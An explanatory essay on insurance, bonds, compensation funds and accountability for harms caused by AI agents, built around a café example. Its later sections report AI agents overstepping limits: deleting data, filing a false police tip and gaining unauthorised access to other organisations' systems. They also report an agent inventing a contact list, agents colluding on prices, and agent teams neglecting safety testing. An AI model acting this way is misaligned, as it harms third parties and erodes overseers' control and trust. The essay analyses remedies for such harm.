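Ben's existing insurance may not cover the loss. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), most of insurers' exposure to agents is in policies that do not mention AI. A claim under such a policy can easily end in a dispute. Insurers have also begun to exclude the risk. Since January 2026, optional clauses from the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the US, have let insurers remove generative AI from general liability cover. WR Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions.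 Standard US general liability policies also exclude lost electronic data, so Ben would probably need a cyber or technology policy for case C anyway.

Some insurers now sell policies specifically for AI, with limits of up to $50 million. These cover problems such as invented answers and data leaks, but Trout and colleagues describe them as expensive, in short supply and often narrow. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures of the underlying AI model, because three companies supply more than 80% of the models that businesses use, and one fault could affect thousands of policyholders. Under that exclusion, Ben would be covered if his own settings caused the deletion, but not if the model did, and he may not have the logs to show which it was. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has a commercial interest in the market he recommends.

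Ana might do better with her own insurance. A cyber policy that covers restoring data could pay her before anyone establishes who was at fault, and her insurer could then try to recover the money from Ben.

Another proposal, by Hua and colleagues, makes cover part of the agent's service. The provider sets aside money to back specific promises, such as never deleting data without permission. A user who reports a broken promise posts a bond, and an independent verifier checks the agent's log. If the provider does not produce a matching log within three days, the user wins. The system detected a violation in 63.6% of the test runs that contained one, and in 79.8% when the agents recorded permissions in a structured form. Its false-positive rate was about 7%. The payout is a fixed sum that may be far below the actual loss. Only a registered claimant can ask for it, so Ana would have to be on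 the register for Ben's agent before it touched her records.

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) separately proposes insuring money that an agent handles. In its example, a customer wants an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars. An underwriter charges 20 cents for cover and makes the company behind the agent lock up $1. If the customer loses the money through a failure that the policy covers, the underwriter pays the claim up to an agreed limit. A customer who declines the cover must sign to accept the whole risk. The scheme protects the person who hands over the money but doesn't cover strangers whom the agent harms.

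Neither scheme settles what the cover should cost. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes estimating losses from records of an agent's behaviour, where it operates and what its customers could lose. That makes sense for software that changes every few months, since past claims may involve a model no longer in use.

### Losses that exceed any fixed bond

Suppose Ben's agent had sent Ana's 500 customer records to a stranger instead of deleting them. A backup would not undo the harm, because nobody could prove that the stranger had destroyed every copy. The loss would depend on what criminals did with the data over several years, and much of it would fall on Ana's customers, who are not parties to the contract.

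Recourse also excludes transfers that nobody can reverse. This seems too strict for a single payment. If an agent sends $4,000 to the wrong account, the loss is $4,000, which an underwriter could cover. Losses are harder to cover when an agent has access to a whole account, or when the transfer sets off further losses.

Harm can also spread from one agent to another. If Ben's agent had changed Ana's stock figures, her agent might have ordered the wrong ingredients, and her supplier's agent might have turned away other customers to fill the order. No one can calculate the maximum loss in advance, because no one knows how many people will be affected.

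A single fault can exhaust a bond even if each loss is small. In tests of Recourse, a bond worth ten maximum payouts was enough for eight simultaneous failures but not for 16. If 200 agents shared one $10,000 bond and a faulty update made each agent cause $1,000 of damage, each victim would get $50.

Insurers face the same problem on a larger scale. If 10,000 customers each have a one-in-1,000 chance of a separate $2,500 loss each year, an insurer can expect about ten losses a year, or $25,000. If the risk is instead a faulty update that hits all 10,000 customers once in 1,000 years, the annual average is still $25,000, but the insurer needs $25 million at once when it happens.

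### Compulsory insurance and a common fund

Compulsory insurance makes it more likely that the person responsible can pay, as it does for car accidents. It would help strangers most, because they cannot check a business's finances before its agent harms them. But liability insurance pays only what the policyholder legally owes. If Ana has to prove carelessness and Ben was careful, his insurer owes her nothing. Compulsory insurance would therefore do little for her without some form of strict liability.

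A duty to insure also requires insurers willing to sell the cover. If they refuse, the duty becomes a ban on using agents, and the recent exclusions show this could happen. The duty should therefore start with agents that can change other people's systems or move large sums, and need not apply to a shopping agent with a $50 limit.

A common fund could pay when the person responsible is unknown, bankrupt or uninsured. Many countries have one for victims of hit-and-run drivers. The Product Liability Directive lets member states set up compensation schemes, preferably funded without public money, for people injured by defective products when no liable company can pay.

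A levy of $1 a year on ten million agents would raise $10 million a year, enough for 4,000 losses the size of Ana's. A flat levy would charge careful and careless providers the same, so the fund should charge more to providers whose agents cause more claims. It should also recover its payments from whoever was responsible. The fund would need strict rules on evidence, because people could invent a loss and blame an unknown agent.

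A fund of that size would be too small to help in a disaster. Trout and colleagues estimate that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it set off an economic slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. They suggest an insurer owned jointly by the largest AI developers, bonds whose investors lose their money if a catastrophe happens, and government guarantees. Developers should pay for any guarantee in advance, because otherwise taxpayers would be insuring them for free.

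## Does compensation keep agents accountable to people?

Suppose an insurer pays Ana the $2,500 for her deleted customer records. That covers her loss, but the same agent could delete another café's records the next day. For agents to be accountable, someone has to answer for what they do, people have to be able to notice harm and object, and the consequences have to change how companies build or run the agents.

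Remedies usually hold someone responsible, at least when there is a sale. Contract law holds Ben to his agent's promises, and a chargeback takes the money from him first. Remedies are worse at detecting harm, because most start only after someone complains. The person who pays also often cannot change the software. When Ben refunds Ana, his provider pays nothing and may never hear about the problem.

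### Who can undo an agent's mistake?

Reid and colleagues, whose framework the Australian government commissioned from the Gradient Institute, distinguish three settings by who governs the agents.

In the simplest arrangement, one organisation runs all the agents. Its staff can stop an agent or return the system to an earlier state without asking anyone. If Ana had one agent to check her café's stock and another to write orders, she could cancel a bad order before it left the café.

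When several organisations share rules, as on a marketplace, none of them can undo a deal alone. Reid and colleagues suggest that the rules name arbitrators, set standards of evidence and allow a cancellation period for expensive commitments. Otherwise each side can insist that its own agent acted correctly. But they warn that these measures work "only at human speed".

On the open internet, agents may meet without any shared rules. Reid and colleagues imagine a purchasing agent that picks a product-comparison tool from a public directory. If the tool skews its results, no board can remove it and the buyer has no forum for seeking a remedy. The buyer could still sue, but would first have to identify the defendant.

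The warning about human speed applies even where the rules are good. Suppose Ana closes the café at 6 p.m. and her agent starts placing an unwanted $40 order every minute. By 8 a.m. it has placed 840 orders worth $33,600. A three-day right to cancel would help, but she would have to contact up to 840 sellers, and some would already have shipped.

Reid and colleagues also suggest clearance periods, which delay when a deal takes effect. With a 24-hour delay, Ana could cancel every order the next morning before any seller had acted on it. The delay would also hold up every order she did want, so it suits an order for 400 aprons better than a taxi booking. A $500 spending limit that only Ana could renew would stop the agent after 12 orders, even if nobody was monitoring it.

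Noticing a mistake in time may still not be enough. In another of their examples, a buyer authorises an agent to spend $20,000, realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it during the negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal at a price above the new limit.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model's task was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out.

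The police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unintended action by Claude. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. That seems fair here, but a more convincing tip could have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person, and neither the detectives nor that person would have had any reason to suspect an AI.

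Nobody could have complained about the harm without knowing about it. Even if the police had known, there was no payment to reverse, and they could not have used a procedure like ADRP, which is open only to the principals. The evidence that an AI had sent the tip was in Anthropic's own logs.

A company can miss incidents even when it holds the logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models were supposed to be offline, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents but missed some transcripts, and the company found the fourth incident, from January, only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review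 the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This found no other incidents as serious.

Such searches can find harm that no victim would report, but the provider must be willing to run them. A provider that never searches its logs avoids the cost of searching and probably most of the claims that a search may reveal. The law could reverse this incentive by making providers pay more for harm that someone else discovers first.

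### Losses that nobody reports

Suppose a provider takes commissions for steering users to more expensive sellers, and a million users each overpay by 50 cents, for a total of $500,000. Few people would spend ten minutes recovering 50 cents, even if they noticed, and people in the trading experiment mostly did not notice such differences. If one user in 1,000 complains and gets a refund, the provider pays back $500.

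When agents agree on prices, few people have a reason to complain, either. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) describes a purchasing agent that agrees with other buyers' agents to cap what they pay suppliers. Suppose ten cafés' agents agree to pay at most $8 for an apron that would otherwise sell for $10. Ben sees ten low offers that look like ordinary bargaining. Ana pays less and may know nothing about the agreement. She could still face an antitrust investigation, then a dispute with her provider over who should have prevented the agreement.

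Pricing software can have a similar effect. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations that adopted it. Margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three sellers. The programs had no way to communicate, but each could learn from experience that rivals matched its price cuts, so cutting prices gained it nothing.

US and EU competition law generally prohibits agreements between competitors, but not independently charging similar prices. A customer who overpaid might therefore have no claim, even with perfect records. A marketplace or competition authority has a better chance of spotting the pattern because it can compare many sellers' prices.

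### When each agent leaves the problem to another

Suppose Ana's agent asks a purchasing service for small aprons, meaning the smallest adult size. The service's agent copies "small" into its order to Ben's agent, which has just filled three school orders and so supplies children's aprons. Each agent can blame another, and none did anything clearly unreasonable.

Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation. Better records help when part of the history is missing or the decisive error is hard to find, but they can't identify a decisive error if there wasn't one.

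Agents may also take less care when they share a job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

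The agents had to choose between safety and savings because they could not achieve both. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people. Treating 27 would cost an average of $1,445 per patient (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500 for all 100).

The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the experiment, about 36 for Opus 4.7, and about 35 for Opus 4.6. It was no more than about 5 points for the two least capable models. But the gap was not always larger for more capable models. When the task was to recommend news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

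Across the models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the sepsis cases than teams did. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less about a problem because others could deal with it. Teams tested the finished program less often, noticed the harm less often and were less likely to try to fix it when they noticed it. After the researchers accounted for these three behaviours, the gap fell to 4 points. The behaviours explained less of the gap in the news task.

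Having agents review each other's work or telling every agent that it was responsible for safety did not reliably help. The most reliable solution combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one agent responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. The experiment covered only Claude models, in teams that shared a goal. Agents that work for different companies have less reason to fix each other's mistakes, so the problem could well be worse in commerce.

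The law can also make one party liable for the whole job. A main contractor is usually liable to the customer for its subcontractors' work and has to recover the money from them. If Ana bought the aprons from the purchasing service, the service should refund her and then try to recover the money from Ben. She would no longer have to work out which agent was at fault, and the service would have a reason to check the whole order before it went through.

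### How complaints could prevent the next failure

If Ben refunds Ana and nobody tells his provider, the next customer may have the same problem. Reid and colleagues therefore want organisations that share a platform to report incidents to each other. Public incident databases mostly contain failures that have already become news, because companies worry about their reputations. A dispute service could help by sending every successful complaint to the provider and publishing a summary without names.

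Providers will report more incidents if a report does not automatically lead to punishment. Under a confidential US aviation scheme, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can generally avoid a penalty. A similar scheme for agents could waive fines, but it should not take away the victim's right to compensation.

Suspension can prevent further harm during a dispute, but operators may be slow to use it. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and another agent created an empty file with a matching name. Four agents then spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The operator banned o3 after months of such inventions, but the ban covered only that platform.

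A suspension should count against the person or company behind the agent, as a marketplace's strikes do. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents per person. Removing one agent would achieve little if its owner had 87 others. But suspending a whole provider could stop thousands of businesses whose agents work well. In case C, withdrawing the agent's permission to delete data might be enough, and the agent could continue taking orders.

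Published dispute rates would let Ana compare providers before she chose one. Card networks already calculate a dispute ratio for each merchant and could do the same for registered agent providers. A provider with 200 successful complaints in 100,000 purchases (0.2%) would rightly look better than one with 50 in 10,000 (0.5%). But a provider could also lower its rate by making complaints difficult, and a scheme that costs each user 50 cents would barely affect the figures. As a check, a regulator could make test purchases, giving several agents the same shopping list and comparing what they paid with the best available offers.

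A collective claim could recover the whole $500,000 from the provider that steered its users. That is enough to pay for lawyers and experts, whom no individual would hire to recover 50 cents. But in the US, arbitration clauses often require customers to claim individually. EU law lets approved organisations sue on behalf of consumers, but Ana is a business customer, so she could not benefit. Sending a million people 50 cents each might cost more than the payments themselves, so the provider should credit their accounts automatically.

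Even without a complaint, regulators can demand logs, investigate suspicious prices and order a provider to change its software. But their powers usually apply only within their own jurisdiction. Reid and colleagues point out that on the open internet, nobody has the authority to revoke an agent's identity everywhere or halt a failure that spreads across platforms.

### Can paying compensation become a licence to harm?

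A company that can pay for harm may come to treat it as an ordinary business cost. In an experiment by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, six Israeli day-care centres began fining parents who picked up their children late. Late pickups roughly doubled, perhaps because parents now saw extra time as something they could buy, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. A provider might similarly pay for the records its agent deletes and leave the agent unchanged.

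Deterrence theorists, who study how penalties affect behaviour, reply that the payment was too low. Suppose a provider's agent deletes ten businesses' records a year, costing each business $2,500, and a safeguard costing $10,000 a year would prevent all ten losses. If the provider has to compensate all ten, it pays $25,000, so the safeguard is worth buying. If only two recover their losses, it pays $5,000 and saves money by leaving the agent as it is.

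To restore the incentive, a court could divide the loss by the chance that the provider has to pay:

payment per successful claim = $2,500 ÷ 0.2 = $12,500

If an agent costs ten businesses $2,500 each and only two file claims, charging the provider $12,500 per claim makes it pay for the full $25,000 loss. Giving all of that money to the two claimants would encourage people to invent losses, so it would be better to give them $2,500 each and put the rest into a common fund. A court would also need to know how often harm goes undetected. Complaints alone cannot provide that figure, but log searches and test purchases could supply a rough estimate.

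Compensation doesn't deter the agent itself, so it has to influence the people who build and run the agent. Publicity can also influence them. Anthropic said it was changing Claude's training after the false tip and similar incidents, and Replit added safeguards after Lemkin's complaint, though no court had ordered either company to pay. The prospect of paying compensation matters more for a little-known provider, which has less reputation to protect.

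Even the right payment does not prevent every harm. If the safeguard cost $30,000 a year, the provider would save money by letting the deletions continue and paying $25,000. That might be tolerable for stock lists that a business can restore, as long as it is fully compensated, but not for leaked medical records or false accusations in a murder investigation, because money cannot undo them. Regulators should prohibit agents from taking such actions and suspend providers that fail to prevent them, even if they are willing to pay.
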